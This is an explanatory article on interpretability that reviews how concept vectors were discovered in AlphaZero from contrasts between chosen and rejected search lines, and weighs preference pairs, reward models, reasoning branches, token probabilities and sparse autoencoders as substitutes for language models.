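# What could replace search rollouts in finding the concepts language models use

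## How concepts were found in AlphaZero by comparing lines of play

Concept discovery is a branch of interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute on the way to their answers. Researchers look for knowledge inside a trained network without deciding beforehand what that knowledge will be. One of the most complete examples involves AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy, and came to play better than any person. In 2023, researchers at Oxford and Google DeepMind searched its internal numbers for ideas that human players do not use, then taught some of them to four top grandmasters.

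Before each move, AlphaZero builds a tree of possible continuations and records how good each one looks. The researchers could therefore compare the network's internal state along the line of play AlphaZero chose with its state along lines it rejected. A large language model ordinarily writes one token (a word or part of a word) after another and leaves no such record. Repeating the experiment on a language model would require some other relevance signal, meaning a way to determine which of two continuations is better, and so which internal differences to examine.

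### Activations, directions and features

For each input, every layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers called an activation. At layer 19 of AlphaZero's network, the layer that matters most below, the activation for one chess position has 16,384 numbers, 256 for each square of the board. This activation is a point in a space with 16,384 dimensions, and a concept vector is a direction in that space which researchers take to represent a concept. To measure how much of the concept a position contains, they multiply the vector and the activation entry by entry and add up the results (the inner product).

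The usual way to find such a direction is with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. A probe is trained on labeled examples, such as positions with and without a threat to the queen, so it can only find concepts that someone has thought to label. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues used probes to read many human chess concepts from the network with good accuracy, although it had never seen a human game.

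A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, with a penalty for using many features at once. Training needs no labels, but someone has to work out afterwards what each feature means. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, trained an SAE on an open-source relative of AlphaZero. Its dictionary had 2,048 features for activations of 256 numbers, and an average activation used about 73 features.

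Neither tool shows that the network uses the direction found. To test this, researchers use steering, in which they add a vector to the activations while the network is running and see how the output changes. *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relates the chess work to research that steers language models, where the same kind of direction has been used to monitor and control behaviour.

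### The tree that AlphaZero builds

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows a tree of continuations and records how often it visited each one and how good each one looked. Older programs judged a position by playing random games from it (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing predecessor of AlphaZero, replaced the random games with a neural network that outputs a policy, which gives a probability for every legal move, and a value, which estimates the chance of winning. It ran 1,600 simulations with this network before each move.

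AlphaZero works in the same way, and *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) divides each simulation into three phases. In selection, the program walks down the existing tree from the current position until it reaches a position it has not yet expanded. In expansion, it adds the legal moves from there to the tree, and the network supplies a policy and a value. In backpropagation, it carries that value back up the path and updates the averages on the way. The rule for choosing a branch during the walk down is roughly this one, which Poupart gives for AlphaZero and its open-source copy:

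$$U(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of move $a$ in position $s$, $P(s,a)$ is the network's prior probability for that move, $N(s,a)$ is the number of visits so far and $c$ is a constant. The second term is large for moves that have a high prior probability and few visits. It shrinks as the search visits a move more often, so the search keeps returning to a move only if its estimated value stays high. After the last simulation, AlphaZero chooses its move based on the visit counts. The search leaves a tree in which every branch has a visit count and a value estimate.

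### From two lines of play to a vector

The preprint *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2023) and the journal article that followed it, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), both define a concept as a unit of knowledge. "Knowledge" means that it helps with some task and that one agent can pass it to another, and "unit" means that it contains nothing superfluous. Both parts of the definition later become steps of the method.

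Schut and colleagues first chose which positions to study. They generated 1,308 games, starting from a range of standard openings because AlphaZero's play is otherwise deterministic. They then compared the final program with an earlier version rated 75 points lower on Elo, the chess rating scale. By the usual formula, the stronger version should score about 0.61 points a game, but the preprint gives 0.68. The researchers kept the 3,974 positions where the two versions picked different moves, reasoning that whatever caused the difference was something AlphaZero learned late, and so was likely to be complex. Schut and colleagues liken this step to contrastive decoding, a way of generating text by comparing two language models.

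For each position, the researchers ran the tree search and paired the rollout AlphaZero chose with a rejected rollout from the same tree to form a contrast pair. A rollout is a sequence of moves continued from a given starting point, here five or ten moves deep, counting each side's move as one. The researchers formed several such pairs per position, using rejected rollouts that diverged from the chosen one at the first move, the second move, and so on.

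Write $z^+_t$ for the activation after $t$ moves of the chosen line and $z^-_{t,j}$ for the activation at the same depth of a rejected line that branched off at step $j$. The concept vector $v$ is the solution of

$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z^+_t \;\ge\; v\cdot z^-_{t,j}\quad\text{for all } t\le T,\; j\le \tilde T .$$

$\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$. Minimising it pushes most entries to exactly zero, which is how the researchers express the "unit" half of their definition. The inequalities require the chosen line to score at least as high as the rejected line at every step. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one, and standard software solves it quickly. The inner product changes perspective with the side to move, so the researchers used every second position for concepts that concern only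 one player.

As printed, though, the formula can be solved trivially by setting every entry of $v$ to zero, which makes both sides of each inequality equal and gives the smallest possible norm. The preprint's appendix lists the solver (the Python package cvxpy) but no margin, normalisation or other rule that excludes this answer. The researchers evidently obtained non-zero vectors, so their code must contain such a rule. Anyone who reimplements the method has to add one, and the natural choice is to require the chosen line's side of each inequality to exceed the other by a fixed margin, such as 1.

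A toy case with three-dimensional activations illustrates the repaired version. Suppose the activation on the chosen line minus the activation on the rejected line is $(2,\ 0.5,\ -1)$. The vector with the smallest L1 norm that gives this difference a score of 1 is $v = (0.5,\ 0,\ 0)$, which puts all its weight on the first entry, where the difference is largest. If a second comparison has difference $(0.2,\ 1,\ 0)$, the old vector scores it at only 0.1 and no longer qualifies. The new solution is about $(0.26,\ 0.95,\ 0)$, which gives both differences a score of 1. The extra rejected line has moved most of the weight to the second entry. The method takes rejected lines from several depths because each one rules out some vectors that fitted the earlier ones by accident.

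The inequalities from one line of play rule out few vectors. A ten-move line yields at most a few dozen inequalities, while the vector has 16,384 entries. A few dozen activation differences in a space that large are nearly always linearly independent, so some vector will satisfy all the inequalities whether or not there is an idea behind the moves. The optimisation therefore produces only candidate concepts. Schut and colleagues say that some or many of their vectors represent known concepts, or nothing beyond a single position.

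### Why AlphaZero might have chosen a line

Comparing the chosen line with another is informative only if there was a reason for the choice. Schut and colleagues distinguish three possibilities. The chosen line may increase the presence of a concept, such as piece activity, or avoid increasing one, such as the loss of a piece. The choice may also be arbitrary because the two lines are about equally good.

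The second case uses the reversed inequality. Because $v$ and $-v$ have the same norm, the reversed problem has the same solution with its sign flipped. Vectors for "more activity" and "less passivity" lie on the same axis, and which description fits is a matter of interpretation.

The third case is the dangerous one, because a vector fitted to an arbitrary choice describes noise. The researchers used statistics from the search tree to keep pairs of nearly equal lines out of the optimisation. They used a rejected line only if AlphaZero rated it at least 0.20 lower in value, on a scale from −1 to 1, and/or if its visit count was lower by at least 10% of the most visited move's count.

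The researchers also tested whether the optimisation could recover human concepts for which they had labels. The simplest was the presence of a given piece. They took 100 grandmaster positions with, for example, a knight, made 100 more by removing it, and looked for a vector that ranked the first set above the second. Other tests used the evaluation terms of the chess engine Stockfish, common openings, and a published suite of strategic puzzles sorted by theme, such as open files or king activity. They fitted the vector on part of the data (90% for most of the labelled sets) and counted how often the inequalities held on the rest. Schut and colleagues report that the method found good vectors from little data. This is stronger evidence that the optimisation works for labelled concepts than for unlabelled ones, where nobody knows in advance that there is one concept to find.

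The preprint also describes a steering experiment, which it calls concept amplification, with a parameter β that sets the strength. In a tuning run on two themes from the strategic suite, the score at layer 19 stayed between 59.75 and 60.42 for strengths from 0.01 to 0.5, then fell to 55.83 at a strength of 2. At layer 23, which lies in the part of the network that outputs moves, the score fell from 59.42 to 40.33 over the same range. So the vectors do affect play, and amplifying one too strongly makes play worse. Almost any vector might do the same at high strength, and the tuning figures include no unamplified network for comparison, so this run cannot show that amplification at the right strength helps.

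### Two filters

The first filter tests whether a vector meets the "knowledge" half of the definition. If it does, another agent should be able to learn it and play better as a result. The researchers searched AlphaZero's games for prototypes, positions where the vector ranks the chosen line above the rejected one at every step. They split these at random into a teaching set and a test set. The student was an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero (a copy saved during training) that played decent chess but did not know the concept. To find one, they took the latest checkpoint whose best move matched the final program's in fewer than 20% of the prototypes.

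The student then trained on the lessons by minimising

$$\sum_{x} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_t(x),\, \pi_s(x)\big),$$

where $\pi_t$ and $\pi_s$ are the move probabilities of teacher and student in position $x$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The test counted how often the student's first choice matched the teacher's on prototypes it had not seen.

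Other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, labelled with the teacher's moves, and learned markedly less. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level that self-play would have needed between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations to reach. Students taught from prototypes also did better on random positions than students taught from random positions did, so some of the benefit probably comes from prototypes being good lessons in general, perhaps because they are sharper or harder than the average position. The rest looks specific to the concept, since students taught from prototypes improved most on the concept they had studied.

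This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, so very few of the vectors that satisfy the inequalities passed a practical test. Schut and colleagues give the figure in the sentence about choosing the student, which suggests that many vectors were removed because no checkpoint was weak enough on them to serve as the student, rather than because teaching failed.

The second filter checks whether a concept is new to humans. The researchers took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, ran both sets through AlphaZero's network, and stacked the activations into two matrices. A matrix's rank is the number of independent directions its rows span. At layer 19 the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, and at layer 23 it was 6,771 and 6,544. The raw inputs had a slightly lower rank for AlphaZero's games (728) than for human games (730), so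 a greater variety of positions does not explain the gap. The researchers treat rank as an informal stand-in for the number of concepts, so they looked for new ones in those two layers.

They then scored each vector. From each matrix they computed a set of basis directions, $u^a_i$ for AlphaZero's games and $u^h_i$ for human games, and asked how well the first $k$ of each could reconstruct the vector:

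$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u^h_i\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u^a_i\Big\rVert^2 .$$

A positive score means the directions from AlphaZero's games describe the vector better than those from human games. A vector passed only if its score was positive for every $k$ tried. This removed 27.1% of the vectors left by the first filter, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

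The novelty filter is the weaker of the two. It compares how AlphaZero's network encodes two samples of games, so a vector can pass because human players seldom reach a certain sort of position, even if they would understand it well. Schut and colleagues accept that a concept that is new by this measure may be closely related to familiar ones. They chose a numerical criterion because they thought judging whether a verbal description sounds new would be even more subjective, and their method produces no verbal descriptions anyway.

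### What the concepts look like

In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are attacking a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep the advantage. In another, a grandmaster developed the bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first put it on g5, provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. Several moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves the black king exposed, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were not there.

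Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind this second example as tactical motifs that serve long-term and preventive aims, often by improving the placement of the pieces. They admit it is hard to say what its prototypes have in common. To understand the concept better, they built a graph. They regressed the presence of each concept on the presence of all the others and drew an edge wherever the coefficient was significant at the 5% level. The graph linked the concept to known ones such as space and recapture.

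The preprint's figures give some reason for caution in reading such links. The researchers dropped 580 of the 1,371 vectors, human and new together, because of correlations above 0.99, so a large share were near-duplicates. The graph of the remaining 791 contained 29% of all possible edges. When a concept has links to so many others, a link to "space" is weak evidence about its meaning. Still, the edges carry some information. In a check on a few concepts, a student taught one of them improved more on its neighbours in the graph than on unconnected concepts.

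### Four grandmasters

The last test was on four grandmasters, whom Schut and colleagues describe as former and current world champions. Each player worked on a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. They first solved puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, counting repeats, and was asked for about five hours of their time, according to the preprint. The players weren't told what the concepts were or which one a puzzle belonged to.

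| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

All four players improved, and together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. The article lists the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, which fits a score of 7 out of 16 (44%) rather than the 7 out of 15 printed beside it, but the difference is immaterial.

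The results for individual concepts are more mixed. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, which Schut and colleagues call statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. The smallest value consistent with eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles is about 0.32, which would put the average at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. This is still evidence of real improvement, but much weaker evidence than a standard error of 0.12 would give. The 13 results also come from only four people, so they are not fully independent.

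Schut and colleagues stress one limitation, sample size, and call the study a proof of concept. Two other limitations matter at least as much for anyone who hopes to copy the design.

A puzzle counted as solved only when the player found AlphaZero's move, although other moves are sometimes just as good. The preprint shows such a case, an endgame where AlphaZero moved a rook to d1, the grandmaster preferred moving the rook or the king to e1, and AlphaZero's line led to a draw. The researchers present it as a failure of their procedure for picking prototypes. In positions like that one, a higher score could mean that a player has become better at guessing which of several equally good moves AlphaZero would choose.

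The article also describes no comparison group for the grandmasters, whereas some machine students learned from prototypes and others from random positions. Four players who spent an hour with AlphaZero's analysis of random positions might have become more willing to consider strange-looking moves too. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players of this class routinely look for non-obvious ideas and so should be hard to prime. That is plausible, but a fifth and sixth player, given random positions, could have helped test it. The study gives good reason to think that the grandmasters learned something from AlphaZero's lines, but it is much less certain that they learned the particular concepts the vectors encode. The experiment with machine students is better evidence for that.

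### A follow-up without the full search

Poupart extended the same idea to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, using sparse autoencoders. He trained one on pairs of better and worse lines and split its dictionary into features the two lines should share and features that should differ. Some of the features he picked out for inspection seemed to concern the safety of pieces or threats by a rook. He also trained a linear probe to tell from the features whether a position came from the better or the worse line. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.54 and 0.58. A perfect classifier would score 1, and guessing between two equally common classes would score about 0.5.

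He built his lines directly from the network's outputs rather than from a full tree search, and drew the worse lines from whatever moves remained once the best one was removed, so many of his pairs may have differed very little in quality. This could account for much of the weak result. Another possible explanation would apply even if the lines had come from a full search. He probed for one direction that separates good play from bad in every position, whereas Schut and colleagues fitted a new vector for each concept and expected it to apply in only a small share of positions. Chess may well have many specific reasons for preferring one line to another and no general one that a linear probe can find.

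## What the search supplied and what a substitute must supply

The optimisation behind AlphaZero's concept vectors needs only pairs of activations and an order within each pair. Any rule that ranks two continuations could provide these, and Schut and colleagues suggest that their methods could carry over to other systems, although they did not try it. But the tree search did at least five separate jobs, and a replacement for it in a language model may do only some of them.

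### The jobs of the search

Both lines in a contrast pair start from the same position. Facts about that position, such as the opening it came from, affect both activations and mostly cancel in the comparison. If the researchers had compared good positions from some games with bad positions from others, a vector could have separated them by an irrelevant difference, such as the number of pawns. The rejected lines could also be serious candidates, so that a good plan was compared with a tempting one. For puzzles sorted by theme, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the chess study, describes choosing the line the search visited most among those worse by the required margin.

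The search also aligns the lines move by move. After six moves, the same side is to play in both, so each activation in one line can be paired with the activation at the same move in the other. Token positions don't align two written answers in this way. At the fortieth token, one answer may be halfway through an equation while the other is still restating the question. A researcher then has to compare a single activation per answer, such as the one at the last token or an average over all tokens, or look only at the point where the two texts diverge.

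The search gave every line a numerical value, so the researchers could drop pairs with nearly equal values. Their cut-off was a difference of 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1, or a tenth of a point per game in expected score. A label of "better" or "worse" does not separate clear preferences from marginal ones, so pairs that differ only by chance stay in the data.

AlphaZero itself judges which plans are better. People supplied only the rules of chess and the definition of winning. This matters for finding concepts that humans lack. A person can often see that one answer is better without knowing why, so human labels do not rule out finding new concepts. But they will not help find concepts whose merits people cannot see, and they will count against ideas that look like mistakes, such as withdrawing a queen from a promising attack.

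Lastly, the search chooses better moves than the network does alone. The preprint argues that general principles are not enough in many endgames and attacking positions, where a player has to calculate, but it does not measure how much strength the search adds. The training procedure is good indirect evidence that the search adds some. According to Poupart, the network learns to predict moves from the search statistics, which would be a poor way to improve the network if the search chose no better moves.

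Poupart tried to replace the search with several formulas that score a move from the network's outputs, including its evaluation of the position one move ahead. In matches with four versions of the network, nearly every formula did worse than playing the move the network already preferred. This suggests that the gain from search is hard to get with little computation, and that looking one move ahead is not enough.

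A search value is an improved estimate, but it can still be wrong. The search evaluates new positions with the same network, so it can repeat the network's errors, and the preprint cites work suggesting that AlphaZero may be vulnerable to inputs altered to mislead it. The value also depends on the program's objective. In one queen endgame, AlphaZero pushed a pawn to g4 and forced a draw. The grandmaster who studied the position called this the wrong move in practice, because other moves kept some winning chances at no risk. Both judgments were reasonable, because AlphaZero evaluates moves against an opponent as strong as itself, for whom all the drawing moves are equal, while the grandmaster was thinking of opponents who make mistakes.

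### What is compared and who judges

Researchers have proposed five main substitutes for the search. The first is the preference pair, which is two answers to one prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The second is the reward model, a network trained on such pairs to give any answer a numerical score. The third is a set of branches, which are continuations sampled from the same point in a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The fourth is token probabilities, which show how strongly a model favours one next token over another, or how far two models disagree about the same token. The fifth is verifiable correctness, which is success that a program can check, such as a matching answer, a passed test or an accepted formal proof.

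A substitute for search must supply both things to compare and a way to decide which is better. The options supply different parts of this, though they are often treated as rivals. Branches supply only the things to compare. A reward model or a checking program can decide which is better, and could in principle be applied to whole answers or to branches. Preference pairs and token probabilities supply both parts.

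| Signal | What is compared | Who judges | Same start? | Aligned step by step? | Numerical gap? | Free of human taste? | Better than the model's first guess? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's search | Lines of 5 or 10 moves | The search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Preference pairs | Whole answers | People, or a model in their place | Yes, the prompt | No | Usually not | No | If the labellers know more than the model |
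| Reward-model scores | Usually whole answers | The reward model | If the prompt is the same | No | Yes | No, it learned from preferences | Uncertain |
| Branches of a trace | Continuations from one point | Left open | Yes, prompt and trace so far | Only until they part | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge |
| Token probabilities | Single tokens | The model, or two models | Yes, all the text so far | Yes | Yes | Partly, since models learn from human text | Not with one model alone |
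| Verifiable correctness | Usually whole answers or proofs | A program | If the problem is the same | No | Only over repeated attempts | Mostly, though people choose the problems | Yes, where a check exists |

The nearest match to AlphaZero combines branches from one point in a trace with a program that judges them. Sampling many continuations from each branch and counting how many reach a correct answer gives a number that can serve as the search value. But this takes a lot of compute. AlphaZero's cut-off corresponds to distinguishing a branch that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 50% of the time. With $n$ continuations from each, the standard error of the difference is about $0.7/\sqrt{n}$, so a gap of 0.1 reaches two standard errors only at about 200 continuations per branch. The steps of the branches also stop lining up after they diverge, and the method needs tasks with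 checkable answers.

Token probabilities provide a perfectly matched start and perfect alignment with almost no computation. But if they come from a single model, the options are ranked only by that model's own first guess. The contrast then shows which options the model rates as more probable, without independent evidence that the ranking is right.

### One vector per position or one for thousands of prompts

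The table leaves out how researchers use the pairs. In the search for new concepts in AlphaZero, researchers derived each vector from a single position, then tested whether it applied to others. Researchers studying language models more often pool their examples from the start. For instance, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) trained standard probes on up to 1,024 examples per dataset, with each probe predicting one property. Pooling is the right procedure for a property like "contains the phrase living room", but for "led to a correct answer" it may produce a direction for correctness in general, which is of little use to someone looking for the separate ideas that made the answers correct.

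A small calculation shows how easily this happens. Suppose the difference between the better and the worse activation always contains a general component $g$ of length 0.5, perhaps the model's confidence that things are going well. Each pair also contains one of 50 specific concepts, all equally common, each of length 1 and at right angles to $g$ and to one another. The average difference over many pairs is

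$$\bar d = g + \tfrac{1}{50}\,(c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_{50}).$$

The average has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with $g$ and 0.04 with any one concept (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). It points almost entirely in the general direction, even though the specific concept was twice as large as the general component in every pair.

Pooling also introduces differences unrelated to the question. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, sorted their prompts by task, answer and length before fitting anything. When they instead pooled the prompts within a task, in the median case most of a probe's coefficient came from differences between these groups, so the probe was largely contrasting answers and lengths. AlphaZero's shared starting positions gave some protection against this, as does comparing two answers to the same prompt, though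 the answers can still differ in length.

Pooling works better when someone has first sorted the examples by idea. To validate their method, the chess researchers fitted one vector to many puzzles on the same strategic theme. At layer 19, the inequalities held on 92% of the test data. Poupart's single direction for all kinds of position did little better than guessing. The two results differ in network, measure and choice of pairs, so the comparison is only suggestive. Even the 92% could come partly from the vector picking up whether a line is going well in general. Testing each theme's vector on puzzles from other themes would help to check this.

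The researchers worked one position at a time because new concepts come with no themes to sort positions by. This produces many vectors that fit a single position by accident, so the method depends heavily on the filters that follow. A single position can also mix ideas. Schut and colleagues note that their method looks for one concept behind each plan, although a plan may involve several. A language-model version could work in the same order, fitting a vector to the contrast on one prompt and then keeping it only if it also ranks the pairs from some other prompts correctly. Requiring it to work on all prompts would bring back the general direction.

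### Starting from a dictionary

Some researchers would instead train a sparse autoencoder on all of a model's activations, with no relevance signal, and only afterwards decide which of its features matter. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* offers a modest precedent. Besides probes, it used non-negative matrix factorisation, an unsupervised method that breaks activations into a few additive parts, and several of those parts made sense to human readers.

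Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the best case for this approach. They accept that sparse autoencoders have often lost to simpler tools at detecting a named concept or making a model express it. But they point out that the researcher supplies the concept in those tasks, while an autoencoder's strength is finding concepts nobody thought to ask about. In one of their examples, researchers studying news headlines trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of texts, picked out the features that predicted how much readers engaged with a headline, and had a language model describe those features in words. They used the descriptions as hypotheses, and more of these proved statistically significant than hypotheses from methods that used no autoencoder.

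An advantage of starting with a dictionary is that it can serve many relevance signals. A researcher can look for features that go with correct proofs and then, without retraining, for features that go with answers people like. The dictionary also separates ideas that an average would blend. It can also contain concepts that are equally active in the better and the worse line, which a contrast would cancel out even if the model relied on them in both.

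Peng and colleagues add that mistakes are easy to catch. Once a feature has a description, researchers can label the texts for that concept directly and test whether it predicts the outcome, without relying on the feature. This is a good safeguard for headlines, but it requires a concept that can be put into words. Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher did not know it would answer the question, even if the concept itself is as familiar as surprise. AlphaZero's concepts were meant to be unfamiliar to everyone, and the chess researchers could describe them only roughly. A feature for such a concept might get a vague or misleading label, fail the check and be discarded.

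The larger difficulty is the number of features. Templeton and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. Nobody can read through that many, and most will have no bearing on any given question. Even so, the list may not be exhaustive, as *Steering LLMs?* (2026) notes.

So a ranking has to come in somewhere, and Peng and colleagues call this step straightforward. Kantamneni and colleagues' results suggest that it can go wrong even in easy cases. They used dictionaries of roughly 16,000 to a million features and kept the 16 or 128 whose average activation differed most between the two classes of text. Among the top eight features for spotting the phrase "living room", one responded to mentions of living rooms, but another responded to objects and materials used in scientific experiments. Across 113 datasets with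 plentiful, balanced data, adding probes built on such features to a set of ordinary probes slightly lowered performance. Peng and colleagues can fairly reply that these were all known concepts. But ranking features by how they differ between two classes is also the obvious way to search for unknown concepts, and a stray feature would be much harder to recognise in that search.

The choice of ranking matters too. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish features that respond to patterns in the input from features that influence the next token, and find that the best features of the first kind can be poor at influencing the next token. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) ranks features by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token, and this steered all three models tested better than using unselected features.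 Neither ranking measures whether a feature helps the model reason well. Measuring that requires knowing which reasoning was better, so the dictionary only postpones the need for a relevance signal.

### A dictionary trained on contrasts

Poupart's contrastive sparse autoencoder combines the two approaches. Its input joins the activation at the starting position to the activation some moves later, in either the better or the worse line. In its two-part dictionary, the features $c$ are those the lines should share and the features $d$ those that should tell them apart. Besides the usual terms for reconstruction and sparsity, training minimises

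$$\lVert c^{+}-c^{-}\rVert_1+\lVert d^{+}\odot d^{-}\rVert_1 ,$$

where the plus sign marks the better line, the minus sign marks the worse one, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The first term pushes the shared features towards equal values in both lines. The second is zero only if no differentiating feature is active in both at once. A further term asks the shared features to reconstruct the starting position on their own, which should leave the others free to represent what changed.

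This keeps the common starting point of the chess experiment while training on 200,000 positions. It also avoids the averaging problem, because different features can represent different reasons for preferring a line. Swapping the two lines doesn't change the formula's result, so the formula alone can show what differs between them but not which is better. That information comes from the linear probe, which Poupart trained on the differentiating features.

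The separation was only partly successful. If it had worked fully, the shared features would have been useless for telling the lines apart. In Poupart's table, a probe on the shared features reached an F1 score of 0.537, compared with 0.566 for the differentiating features and 0.578 for both together. Poupart writes that the shared features did better, which contradicts the table, but the scores are so close to guessing that the order hardly matters. Some features of both kinds were also of little use as concepts. Among the shared features, 153 were active on fewer than one input in a thousand, while 119 of the differentiating features were active on more than a tenth of inputs. Poupart also found that some features had memorised a particular line of play or square.

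Nothing in the formula is specific to chess. For a language model, a prompt could replace the starting position and two answers could replace the two lines, as long as the answers in each pair clearly differ in quality.

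## Preferred and rejected answers as the contrast

Language model developers already collect many preference pairs to train models, either through a reward model, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or directly, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO). LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, has released datasets of about 100,000 and 140,000 such comparisons.

There is a good case for using pairs of preferred and rejected answers as a relevance signal. The two answers share a prompt, much as AlphaZero's lines shared a starting position. The pairs cover advice, fiction and political argument, where no program could check an answer. *SparseRM* (2025), a paper on preference modelling, notes from earlier work on RLHF that people tend to be more reliable at choosing between two answers than at scoring each one consistently. Above all, the pairs shape the models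 trained on them. If training rewards whatever sets the chosen answers apart, it pushes a model to represent that difference internally, which makes the difference a reasonable place to look for the model's concepts.

### A small dictionary of differences

The most thorough attempt to find out what such pairs contain is *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which applies a sparse autoencoder to seven preference datasets. It distinguishes measurable preferences from expressed ones. The measurable preferences are the ways in which paired answers differ, and they depend only on how the answers were produced. If both answers in every pair are polite, for example, no number of labels will reveal whether people like politeness. The expressed preferences are the differences that predict which answer people chose.

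To find the measurable preferences, the researchers use an OpenAI model to convert each answer into a text embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content. They subtract one answer's embedding from the other's and train an autoencoder on the differences, separately for each collection. Each autoencoder has only 32 features, far fewer than is usual in the field, and about four are active for a typical pair. Adding more features mostly produced near-duplicates. A feature's value can be positive or negative, so the sign of a single emoji feature shows which answer has more emoji.

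A language model then reads five pairs on which a feature is strongly active and describes the difference in words. Another model applies that description to 300 further pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if these judgements correlate significantly with its values. To find the expressed preferences, they fit a logistic regression for each remaining feature:

$$\Pr(y=1)=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell_\Delta)$$

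Here $y$ is 1 if the annotator chose the first answer, $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$, $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. Without the length term, any feature that tends to appear in longer answers could look like a preference in its own right. The coefficient $\beta_j$ measures how strongly feature $j$ is associated with an answer being chosen. Movva and colleagues call this a correlation, but add that a model can learn from it whether or not it reflects the annotator's reasons.

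### What the pairs contain

The way the answers are sampled determines which concepts the contrast can reveal, before anyone labels them. Annotators for two of the collections, PRISM and Community Alignment, had the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM took its answers from 21 different models, and its features mostly concern tone and whether an answer engages with the question. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers, with instructions to make their values diverse, and the features concern content, such as whether an answer gives practical steps or advice about one's mindset.

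The labels add a direction to each feature. These are some of the larger or more telling effects, expressed as the change in an answer's predicted win rate with length held constant:

| Collection | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses Markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold type) | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness) | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
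| PRISM | Won't give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement in place of guidance | +10 |

To measure how much of people's choices the features explain, Movva and colleagues predicted the labels from the 32 values alone. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Averaged over five of the collections, the AUC was 0.672 for the features and 0.766 for a reward model they trained on the same data. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on LMArena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF.

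About two-thirds of the average gap comes from using embeddings in place of a trained reward model, before the autoencoder is applied. A regression on the full embeddings averages about 0.703, which is 0.06 below the reward model. Replacing the 1,536 embedding numbers with four active features lowers the average by another 0.03. The small dictionary is a good summary of the embeddings, which are a poorer summary of what people respond to.

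Some annotators for Community Alignment wrote down why they preferred an answer, and the method did not use these explanations. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive ones. This is decent evidence that the features pick out what annotators noticed, but weaker evidence about what they liked. The judge was told to ignore direction, so an annotator who praised an answer for discussing AI would count as a match for the feature "does not discuss AI". Three outside researchers also rated 47 of the predictive features. By their median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer.

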